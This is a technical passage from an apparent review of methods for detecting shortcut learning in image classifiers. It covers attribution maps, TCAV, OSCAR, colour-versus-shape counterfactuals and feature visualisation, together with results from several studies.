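| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

When the tag was in the picture, the maps highlighted it both for networks that relied on it and for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the input gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright tag on such a map is therefore weak evidence about whether the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for both true detections and false alarms.

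Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a user who does not know about the signal and has only images without it. They compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on these images. For guided backpropagation the similarity was between 0.64 and 0.75, so the maps looked much alike. For the other three methods it was 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. This difference is of limited use in practice, because a user normally has one network, with no normal copy to compare it with, and no map of an untagged X-ray can highlight a tag.

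The background blur was the hardest signal to detect, and none of the attribution methods found it reliably, even when the experimenters knew where to look. The blur had a definite place in the image, so attribution maps can miss even a localised cue. Unlike a tag, which adds visible marks to a few pixels, a blur removes fine detail from many.

The study covered two other kinds of explanation. In TCAV, a version of concept activation, the user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as pictures with the tag. TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the concept and measures how the class score changes along it. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised no false alarms for normal networks. When the user tested only ordinary clinical concepts, TCAV could not distinguish a spurious network from a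 normal one.

The other kind ranks training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. For test images that contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it when the network relied on it than when it did not. This held for all three signals, but a user would have to know the signal to choose the right test image and notice the pattern.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median rating for a network that relied on a planted signal.

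| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people slightly more doubtful of the network, but only those who used TCAV and had been warned about possible signals rejected it. Even with the warning, people who used attribution maps went no further towards rejection than the middle of the scale.

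### When the network combines several cues

In the planted-signal study, one signal determines one class. A network may instead combine cues, for instance using the background only when the bird is small. Kim and colleagues built a set of simulations called SMERF to test how well maps perform with such rules.

The images are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. Each image can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, which makes twelve possible combinations. In each of seven settings, two simple and five complex, the researchers choose a rule and label the images by it. In one simple setting, the label depends on the large box alone. In one complex setting, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. In another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

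After training, they check the network on new images from each combination. Because some of these images differ by only one object, near-perfect accuracy on all of them is good evidence that the network follows the intended rule. The rule determines which objects a correct map should highlight and which to leave out.

Kim and colleagues tested ten attribution methods and counted a map as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the right objects was above 0.5. In the simple settings, most methods did reasonably well on average, but all failed in some cases. Adding objects to the images made the maps worse, even when those objects had no effect on the label. In the complex settings, no method reached an IoU of 0.5. The maps often highlighted irrelevant objects, and maps of networks with different rules looked alike. A user who didn't know the rule could not have recovered it from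 the map. In a repeat of the experiment with natural backgrounds, the worst cases were even worse.

These tasks are much easier than recognising a bird in a photograph, so the difficulty of the images is unlikely to explain the poor results. The researchers found similar results with two larger standard architectures, AlexNet and VGG16, which suggests the problem isn't limited to small synthetic networks.

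The SMERF tests also included adversarially trained networks. Earlier work had suggested that the input gradient highlights the relevant features more accurately in such networks. The tests confirmed this for the simple rules, but for the complex rules the problem persisted with every method.

If a network's attribution map concentrates on the bird after robustness training, the network may have stopped relying on the background. But adversarial training can also make the gradient a better guide to what the network was already using, so the map may have changed more than the reliance did. Comparing the maps from before and after training is not enough to separate these effects.

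### Cues that leave no mark on the map

A shortcut can also cause an error when it is missing. Bacha and George trained ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to use the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The map did not show the network's reliance on the red square, because the test image did not contain one.

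Their solution is to look for the cue in the training images. They first measure how similar a training image and a test image are in their effect on the network's parameters $\theta$. For losses $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ on the two images, this is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

If $S$ is positive, a training step on the training image should lower the loss on the test image, and if $S$ is negative, the step should raise it. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels gives a map of the parts of that image that matter most for the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the map highlighted the red square.

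To test the method more systematically, Bacha and George used pictures of dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10. They varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch in the lower right corner from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, and trained a small network from scratch each time. Then they put the same patch on test pictures of ships. As the share rose, the network misclassified more of the patched ships as dogs. Its accuracy on dogs without the patch did not fall much until nearly all the dog pictures in the training set had one.

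For each share, they took five patched ships and the ten training images that most increased the loss on each, and drew the maps for each pair. As the patch became more common, a larger proportion of the top 10% of pixels fell inside it. So across the networks, the maps tracked the errors on patched ships, which are a direct measure of reliance. The sample is small, at 50 image pairs per network, and a solid square in a fixed corner is about the easiest cue to detect with a map.

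They also tested whether the highlighted pixels matter. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour and took one training step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% of the pixels raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels shrank as they kept more of the image, and at 70% it was no longer statistically significant.

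Other cues cover the whole image. Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, gave each class of training images a slightly different tint and then tested the network on untinted images. On a set of chest X-rays with three classes, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 34.1%, about the level of guessing. When they replaced the tint with a faint pattern like that of a faulty camera sensor, accuracy fell to 33.7%.

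They then measured how much the attribution maps of each network differed from those of a network trained on clean images. As a control, they trained a second network on clean images and measured how much its maps differed from those of the first clean-trained network.

| Difference from the clean network's maps | Second clean network | Tint | Sensor pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 9.7 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
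| SmoothGrad | 7.5 | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 | 24.9 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The tint ruined the network but changed its maps hardly more than retraining on the same clean data did. The sensor pattern did change the maps, except those from the input gradient. Müller and colleagues conclude both that attribution methods struggle to detect simple shortcuts and that they should allow people to identify them. Their results support the first conclusion for the tint and the second for the sensor pattern. The control also shows that two networks with the same training data and settings can have visibly different maps without any difference in shortcuts.

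### Pooling maps over a dataset

Defenders of attribution maps can argue that researchers should judge a network by many maps rather than one. Over thousands of images, errors in individual maps may average out, making a weak but recurring pattern visible.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an early method of this kind. It computes an LRP map for each image, shrinks the maps to a low resolution and groups similar ones into clusters. A person then looks at the clusters instead of the individual pictures. Its best-known finding was that a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, used a photographer's copyright tag in the corner of many horse pictures to recognise horses. A bright corner that could easily pass for noise in a single map is much harder to overlook when a whole cluster of horse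 pictures shares it.

SpRAy needs no labels for the cue, and later methods have used its clusters as group labels for retraining. But a person has to decide whether a cluster reflects a shortcut, because pictures may also be grouped together when the objects in them have the same position.

OSCAR, a more recent method, replaces the inspection with a statistical test for one suspected attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks: the one under test, one trained on the same task with data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated, and one trained to predict the attribute itself, such as the sex of the person in the picture.

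The method divides each image into regions, averages the attribution scores in each and ranks the regions from most to least important. For each network, it then takes the median rank of every region over the whole test set. This gives three rankings, $r_{\text{test}}$, $r_{\text{bal}}$ and $r_{\text{attr}}$. OSCAR fits a straight line that predicts $r_{\text{test}}$ from $r_{\text{bal}}$, and another that predicts $r_{\text{attr}}$ from $r_{\text{bal}}$. It keeps what the lines leave unexplained and correlates the two remainders:

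$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{\text{test}} - \hat r_{\text{test}}(r_{\text{bal}}),\;\; r_{\text{attr}} - \hat r_{\text{attr}}(r_{\text{bal}})\big)$$

Suppose the task is to recognise blond hair, and the network under test ranks the lower face higher than one would expect from the balanced network. If the network that predicts gender does the same, $\rho$ is positive, which suggests that the network under test uses gender to predict hair colour.

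Achara and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and on chest X-rays and brain scans, where the suspected attribute was the patient's sex. The CelebA network learned from 10,000 faces that included only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. With ResNet-50, $\rho$ was at least 0.96 on CelebA, at least 0.90 on the X-rays and 0.89 on the brain scans. When the researchers added more images from the rare groups, $\rho$ fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on CelebA, while accuracy on the worst group rose. The score therefore fell as reliance fell, and it was stable when they retrained the networks from different starting points.

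They also measured how well each network encoded gender by fitting a linear classifier to the last hidden layer to predict it. The classifier's area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.982 for the heavily biased CelebA network and 0.972 for the balanced one. The two networks encoded gender almost equally well, although they differed greatly in how much they relied on it. Probing the activations alone would not have revealed the improvement seen in both $\rho$ and worst-group accuracy.

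Achara and colleagues tested the maps further by using them to weaken the suspicious regions inside the network and strengthen the others. On CelebA, this raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the maps' regions were shifted to the wrong places, accuracy stayed at about 21% on average, so the location of the regions evidently mattered on this dataset. On the chest X-rays, ResNet-50 improved only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and a second architecture did slightly worse than before.

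A high $\rho$ is still only evidence of correlation. Two networks can rank the same region highly but use different features of it. For example, one might use hair colour and the other hair length, and OSCAR would still register agreement about the hair. The median ranking can also hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images.

The second of these problems led to a follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same three networks but calculates the correlation for each image separately. Each image then has two maps, one of the regions that support agreement with the attribute network and one of the regions that support agreement with the balanced network. The method sorts these pairs of maps into groups, usually eight, so that it can find several patterns in one dataset.

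Errors were highly concentrated in some groups. In one CelebA group, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, most of which showed blond men. The researchers also used the groups to predict which new images the network would misclassify. Across the five datasets they tried, the 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained clearly more than 20% of the errors.

Their masking experiments are more informative about reliance. They covered one eighth of each image, choosing regions that the maps tied to the task, regions that the maps tied to the shortcut, or random regions. For ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds, they recorded accuracy and the gap between the best and worst groups, which started at 24.2 percentage points.

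| Regions covered | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | −26.5 | +58.8 |
| Random | −8.7 | +35.1 |
| Shortcut | +1.3 | +1.7 |

The task maps passed this test easily. The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker. Covering the source of a shortcut should narrow the gap between the groups, but on Waterbirds the gap grew slightly. One reason may be that the background fills most of a Waterbirds picture, so much of it stayed visible. On the chest X-rays, covering the shortcut regions of each image narrowed ResNet-50's gap from 41.4 to 29.6 points. Scaling the features inside the network worked more consistently than covering pixels, but on Waterbirds it only reduced a vision transformer's gap from 41.6 to about 32 points.

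### Labels, masks and a place in the image

The methods differ in how much a user must already know about the shortcut, and in what they assume about its location.

| Method | Labels or masks for the cue | Other requirements | Assumption about place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single map, judged by eye | None | A test image that contains the cue | The cue has its own region |
| IoU with a mask | An object mask for each image | A rule for how much of the map to keep | The object and the cue do not overlap |
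| Maps of training images | None | The training data | The cue has its own region in training images |
| SpRAy | None | A person to interpret the clusters | The cue recurs in similar places |
| OSCAR | Attribute labels, no masks | Roughly balanced data and two more networks | The same region means the same thing in every image |
| Shortcut groups | Attribute labels, no masks | As for OSCAR | The place may vary between groups of images |

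OSCAR and its successor require the user to name an attribute first, so they are of little help with shortcuts that nobody suspects. Achara and colleagues suggest looking for candidates with methods that search for groups of images with many errors, then testing the candidates one at a time.

All of these methods also describe a cue by its location. OSCAR can handle a cue that spreads over many regions, as sex seems to do in chest X-rays, provided the regions still differ in importance. But on images of tissue samples and skin lesions, where the spurious feature was the source of the image, weakening the shortcut regions did not reliably reduce the gap between groups. Achara and colleagues point out that staining, colour calibration and texture may be hard to isolate by location. A digit's colour is even harder to isolate this way because it occupies the same pixels as the digit's shape.

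## Can an attribution map tell colour from shape?

If an attribution map gives high scores to the pixels of a red 7, it suggests that those pixels mattered, but it doesn't show whether the network used their colour or their arrangement. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe such maps as showing "where" the important features are but not "what" they are. In their example, a network identifies a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe, but the network could have used the colour of these marks, their shape, or both.

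### Two models with the same map

Take images of 3 by 3 pixels, where each pixel $p$ has a red value $r_p$ and a green value $g_p$ between 0 and 1. The background is black, and a digit 1 fills the middle column in pure red. Two linear models score the image:

$$F_A(x)=\sum_p (r_p-g_p), \qquad F_B(x)=\sum_p t_p\,(r_p+g_p)$$

Model A sums red minus green over all pixels, so its output does not depend on where the stroke is. Model B does not depend on colour because it uses only the sum of the two channels. It compares that sum with a template for the digit 1, in which $t_p$ is $+1$ in the middle column and $-1$ in the two outer columns.

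| Image | Score of model A (colour) | Score of model B (shape) |
|---|---|---|
| Red stroke in the middle | 3 | 3 |
| Green stroke in the middle | −3 | 3 |
| Red stroke on the left | 3 | −3 |

Swapping the red and green channels flips the sign of model A's score, and moving the stroke to the left flips the sign of model B's. Neither change affects the other model's score.

Gradient times input, a common way to draw a map, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value and adds the results over the channels. This gives $r_p-g_p$ for model A and $t_p(r_p+g_p)$ for model B. For the red stroke in the middle, the two maps are identical, with 1 on the three stroke pixels and 0 everywhere else, although model A uses only colour and model B uses only shape.

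Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same two maps, because the models are linear. So does occluding one pixel at a time with black. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, also combines the colour channels for display.

Neither map is wrong, since the scores in each add up to 3, the model's output. But a user would probably take model A's map as evidence that the model recognises the digit. With a realistic digit, the map from model A, the colour model, could look better than model B's, because it would trace every stroke evenly while model B's could have gaps wherever the template is close to zero.

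The raw gradient does separate the models, provided one keeps the channels apart and the signs intact.

| Raw gradient | Middle column | Outer columns |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, red channel | +1 | +1 |
| Model A, green channel | −1 | −1 |
| Model B, red channel | +1 | −1 |
| Model B, green channel | +1 | −1 |

Model A's gradient is flat across the image and has opposite signs in the two channels. Model B's gradient follows the template and has the same sign in both channels. Adding the channels gives model A a blank map, because $+1$ and $-1$ cancel. Taking absolute values, as is usual for input-gradient maps, gives both models a value of 1 everywhere, so their maps are identical again.

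Multiplying by the input sets every black pixel to zero, so the outline of the digit in model A's gradient-times-input map comes entirely from the image. In model B's map, the image determines which pixels can have a nonzero score, and the template determines its sign and size. In the raw gradients, all the spatial structure comes from the model.

The gradients of deep networks also depend on the image, so this clean division does not hold for them. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a colour detector built from convolutions that process one pixel at a time and output 1 where the pixel matches a target colour. The detector applies the same rule at every position, so any outline in its attribution map, even a raw gradient map, must come from the image.

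### A map in the right place

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a case that closely resembles model A. It uses a version of coloured MNIST in which each of the ten digits has its own colour in training, while the test set shuffles or inverts the colours. A simple convolutional network reached 100% accuracy in training but 23% in the test, so it had relied mostly on colour. When given a 0 painted in the colour of the training 9s, the network classified it as a 9, and the Grad-CAM map lay on the digit. The map correctly located the object the network was using, but did not show whether the network was using its colour or its shape.

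Their second experiment tested whether correcting the map would also correct the network. They built a dataset, CLEVR-Hans3, from computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training and validation images but can be any colour in the test images. The second class has a similar confounder, the material of a small sphere. A standard network's score fell from 99.55% on the validation set to 70.34% on the test set, apparently mainly because of the grey cube.

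Stammer and colleagues then trained the network with an extra penalty that pushed its maps towards masks of the relevant objects. The maps highlighted those objects clearly, but test accuracy rose only to 70.77%. The grey cube is a relevant object, so a mask of it includes the shortcut. On a version with seven classes, the same penalty raised test accuracy from 84.50% to 89.26%, so correcting where the maps highlight can sometimes help.

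They also tried a model that first converts the scene into a list of objects with their size, shape, colour and material, and then classifies the list. This let them penalise the use of "grey" directly. Test accuracy on the first class rose from 52.98% to 83.50%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%, so accuracy on the other two classes must have fallen.

Maps may also draw people's attention away from colour. In a user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw attribution maps more often named parts such as legs, tail and outline as important to the classification, while those without maps more often mentioned colour and background.

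### Colour patches and colour casts

An attribution map can reveal some colour cues. Some skin-lesion photographs, for example, contain coloured patches next to the lesion, which a map can highlight separately from the lesion. A colour cast, however, covers both the lesion and the surrounding skin. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, distinguish well-localised artefacts, such as plasters and rulers, from slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners. They add that a network may represent the colours that indicate a dangerous lesion together with natural variation in skin tone, so that even its internal features do not separate the two.

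Model A illustrates how a colour cast could appear in an attribution map. Suppose a grey pixel has brightness $b$ in both channels, and a reddish cast changes its values to $(1+c)\,b$ in red and $(1-c)\,b$ in green. Gradient times input then gives the pixel a score of $2cb$. The map is a faint copy of the photograph, with the highest scores on the brightest areas, whatever they depict.

Some shortcuts have no visible form. Achara and colleagues note that networks can classify a person's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot identify the features that make this possible. Even if an attribution map highlighted the correct region, an expert might still be unable to name the cue.

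### Maps for separate colours and channels

One way to recover the missing "what" is to draw several maps. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, paint random parts of an image in colours from a fixed set and record the classifier's confidence $M$ in the class. The score for colour $k$ at pixel $p$ is a difference between two averages over many such paintings:

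$$S(p,k)=\mathbb{E}\left[M \mid p \text{ painted in colour } k\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[M \mid p \text{ left unchanged}\right]$$

For a stop sign, their method produced one map for each of five colours, and red around the rim of the sign contributed much more than the other colours. An ordinary map of the same image only highlighted the area around the word "STOP". The method would also distinguish the two linear models, because painting a red stroke pixel green lowers model A's score by 2 and leaves model B's unchanged. However, a sign with random coloured blotches looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network may partly be reacting to the blotches.

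Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, splits the map by the network's internal channels instead. It adds a filter to LRP's backward pass. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to the neuron's total input $z_j$, CRP passes back

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for the channels one wants to examine and 0 for the rest of the layer. The result is a separate map for each channel. To find out what a channel responds to, the researchers collect the images in which it contributed most to a prediction and show only the relevant parts.

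For the Northern Flicker, a dotted texture contributed most to the prediction. The examples for one channel contained black or brown eyes, and those for another were all red. The researchers named the red channel "red spot", but it also contributed at a red stripe in the tail feathers, which suggests that it responds more to colour than to round shape. The name is still their interpretation of a handful of pictures, and a picture of a green spot would test it better.

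In a user study, people judged whether a thick black border around the image had influenced a classifier. The table shows how often they were right when the border had an influence and when it did not.

| Explanation | Border had an influence | Border had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

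CRP helped, though participants rated it the least clear of the five methods in the study. The border also has its own location, so the study did not test whether people could separate colour from shape.

### Concept activation vectors

TCAV, one of the methods in the planted-signal study, looks for a direction in the network's activations, so a property such as "red" needs no location. To find this direction, called a concept activation vector (CAV), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, train a linear classifier to separate pictures of the concept from random ones by their activations $f(x)$ at one layer. The CAV is the unit vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. If $h$ computes the class score from those activations, the sensitivity of an image $x$ to the concept is

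$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the proportion of images in a class for which $S(x)$ is positive. To exclude meaningless directions, TCAV repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images and tests whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, the method confirmed that "red" was important for fire engines.

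The TCAV paper tested its method on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. Each network's accuracy on images without captions showed roughly how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy. Fifty people who saw attribution maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

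The linear classifiers could detect colours with high accuracy at every layer of the network. This is evidence that the network encodes colour, but not that it relies on colour. TCAV adds the gradient to test for reliance, but this does not help if the concept vector mixes two concepts.

TCAV can give model B the maximum score of 1 for "red", even though the model ignores colour. If the red pictures and the comparison pictures contain the same shapes, the vector for "red" has no effect on model B's score. But if the red pictures contain slightly more strokes in the middle column, the vector tilts towards the template, and $S(x)$ becomes slightly positive for every image. TCAV counts only the sign of $S(x)$, so these small values are enough to produce the maximum TCAV score.

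*Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that a trained network had a misleadingly high TCAV score for red on the class of striped triangles, in a dataset where "red" and "triangle" were mildly associated. *Cause and Effect*, a 2021 paper on concept-based explanations, removes shape from its colour examples for coloured MNIST by shuffling each digit's pixels before colouring them.

Correlations in the images used for the audit can also mislead. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a network on skin-lesion photographs and then audited it on photographs to which they had added a microscope lens. The lens did not appear in the training photographs. As it became more correlated with melanoma in the audit images, a linear probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance, and the CAV scores stayed high.

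Their own method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome. By this measure, the lens explained less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers. Across networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of melanoma images, the share it explained at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. ICON also works for concepts without a location, such as sex, which it identified as a shortcut in a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans with 60% accuracy.

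ICON's shares are estimates, however. In simulations with known answers, its error at the last hidden layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the next best method. It also needs labels for every concept, though it reports how much variation the listed concepts leave unexplained.

### Changing only the colour

The most direct test is to change the colour, keep the shape and compare the outputs. This is easy with coloured digits, because one can repaint the strokes exactly. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) uses repainted digits to calculate the true effect of colour on a classifier's output. TCAV and another baseline tended to overestimate this effect.

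Exact repainting is rarely possible in photographs, so researchers use generative models to produce counterfactual images, which show how a picture would look if one property were different. In the CaCE experiments, a generative model produced versions of each digit in 13 colours, and the effects estimated from these images were close to the true ones. Delzer and Bender describe another use, searching for the smallest change to an image that would flip the classifier's decision. If that change is a new colour on the same shape, the classifier relies on colour. Nobody has to suspect colour beforehand, but a generative model may alter the shape too, so one has to compare the original and altered images carefully.

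Simpler edits need no generative model, but each has its own weakness.

- Swapping the red and green channels works well on Colored MNIST, where both colours occur with every digit in training, so the edited images still look familiar to the network. In a photograph, the swap can produce green skin or red grass, and a wrong answer may only reflect the strangeness of the picture.
- Shifting the hue by a small amount keeps photographs more realistic, but the shift may be too small to affect a network that distinguishes only broad colour categories.
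- Converting the image to greyscale removes the hue but can preserve the cue as brightness. The standard conversion gives green about twice the weight of red, so a pure red digit comes out darker than a pure green one. A fair test has to give both digits the same brightness.

If changing an image's colours changes a classifier's output, the classifier relies on colour, but colour is not necessarily a shortcut. A lesion's colour can be medically relevant, and a classifier that ignored it might do worse.

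## How does feature visualisation work, and can it be trusted?

Feature visualisation starts from noise and builds a picture that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, such as a neuron, a channel, a direction in a layer or the output for one class. If the picture for "hummingbird" contained a bird feeder, the network would probably associate feeders with hummingbirds. The method needs no test image, and nobody has to suspect a particular cue beforehand. Repainting an object, by contrast, tests directly whether a network relies on its colour, but somebody has to suspect colour first.

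### From noise to a picture

Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on the image $x$. The method, also called activation maximisation, looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $R$ is a penalty for unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its weight. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages noise. The search works like training, except that the network's parameters stay fixed and the pixels change. With a step size of $\eta$, each step is

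$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that activation maximisation can find a local maximum, an image that small changes cannot improve. A very different image might activate the unit more.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the version that later critics tested. It has four steps.

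1. Start from random noise.
2. Shift, scale and rotate the image slightly at random, by up to 16 pixels, 5% and 5 degrees.
3. Change the image a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,560 times in all.

Without the random shifts, the search tends to produce fine-grained, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly, much like adversarial examples. Many of these patterns activate the unit only when they line up exactly with the network's pixel grid, so they lose their effect when the image moves.

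Olah and colleagues also search over the image's Fourier coefficients rather than its pixels. These coefficients describe the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and they are scaled so that fine detail grows more slowly during the search. For colour, the search uses combinations of the red, green and blue channels that are uncorrelated in the training images.

### Where the colours come from

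The choice of colour coordinates affects the hues in the finished picture. In most photographs, a pixel's red and green values rise and fall together because both depend on brightness. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the two channels, a step of plain gradient ascent in the uncorrelated coordinates changes a pixel's colour by an amount proportional to $\Sigma\,\nabla a$, where $\nabla a$ is the ordinary gradient for that pixel.

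Of the two linear models from the previous section, model A scores red minus green, and model B matches red plus green to a template for the digit 1. If values must stay between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring image for model A is a uniform red field. The highest-scoring image for model B is a yellow stroke on a black background, because full red and full green together make yellow. Feature visualisation therefore distinguishes two models that had identical attribution maps.

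However, model B's picture has a colour even though the model ignores hue, and that colour can change with $\Sigma$. Suppose red has a variance of 3 in the training images, green has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. On the stroke, model B's gradient is 1 in both channels, so the step is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

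Red grows twice as fast as green, and the stroke looks orange until both channels reach their limit.

The reverse can happen to model A. If both channels have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, its gradient of $(1,-1)$ becomes a step of $(0.1,-0.1)$, while model B's gradient of $(1,1)$ becomes $(1.9,1.9)$. Differences in hue then grow 19 times more slowly than brightness, so the picture for a model that relies entirely on colour could be pale if the search stops early. The ratio would differ in practice because Olah and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

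With enough steps, both linear models reach the same best image whichever coordinates the search uses. Deep networks have many local maxima, and the coordinates can influence which one the search reaches. Olah and colleagues found that their images kept improving as they greatly increased the number of steps, so the search had not converged.

Colour in a feature visualisation is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on colour. A fair comparison of a network before and after robustness training uses the same colour coordinates, random changes, penalty and number of steps, and repeats the search from several starting points. Measuring $\Sigma$ separately on each network's training set would be a mistake, because if one set lacked the colour cue, the pictures could differ in colour even if the networks relied on colour equally.

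### Two searches for shortcuts in ImageNet

Feature visualisation has helped researchers find shortcuts that nobody had listed in advance. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for them in the 2,048 neurons of the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight in the class score and kept the five neurons with the highest products.

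Five crowd workers then judged each neuron. They saw the five images that activated it most, heat maps of where it was active, and versions of the images optimised to activate it more. Singla and Feizi labelled the neuron spurious for that class if most workers said it responded to the background or a separate object, and core if most chose the main object.

The optimised images helped when a heat map was ambiguous. In one case, the map covered both a cougar and some wires, while the optimised image strengthened the wires. This helped show what the feature responded to, which attribution maps leave out.

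For each neuron, Singla and Feizi then took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and used their heat maps as masks for the core or spurious feature. A second crowd study found that the neuron's label applied to these images with 95% accuracy. Researchers can use the resulting dataset of 52,521 images to test whether noise in the core or the spurious regions harms a model's performance more.

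Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched for combinations of neurons instead. Let $\phi(x)$ be the penultimate activations and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. Multiplying them entry by entry gives $\psi_k(x)=w_k\odot\phi(x)$, which lists each neuron's contribution to the class score. The researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these lists for the training images of one class. PCA finds the directions $v_l$ along which the images differ most. The contribution of component $l$ to the class score is

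$$\alpha_l(x)=\langle \mathbf{1},v_l\rangle\,\big\langle \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\;v_l\big\rangle$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The contributions of all components add up to the class score, apart from a constant. A component can therefore pick out a subgroup of the training images, such as the hummingbirds at feeders.

Neuhaus and colleagues visualised a component by starting from a plain grey image and maximising $\alpha_l$, changing the image by at most 30 in the $\ell_2$ norm. They did this for the top 128 components of each class and kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher marked a component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the top training images also contained that feature, and the Grad-CAM maps did not focus on the class object. Labelling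 all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. A second person then checked the components marked as spurious.

| | *Salient ImageNet* | *Spurious Features Everywhere* |
|---|---|---|
| Classes examined | 232 | 1,000 |
| Candidates per class | 5 neurons | 10 PCA components |
| Spurious features found | 160 | 322 |
| Classes with at least one | 93 | 230 |

Singla and Feizi found shortcuts in 40% of the classes they examined, and Neuhaus and colleagues found them in 23%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common shortcuts are, because Singla and Feizi chose classes on which several models had particularly high or low accuracy, and Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues strong enough to make a model predict the class when the object was absent.

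Neuhaus and colleagues also checked their findings on real photographs. They found pictures of feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus that four ImageNet classifiers labelled as hummingbirds, freight cars and koalas respectively, although the pictures contained none of these. This is much better evidence that the classifiers rely on such features than the visualisations alone, but it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

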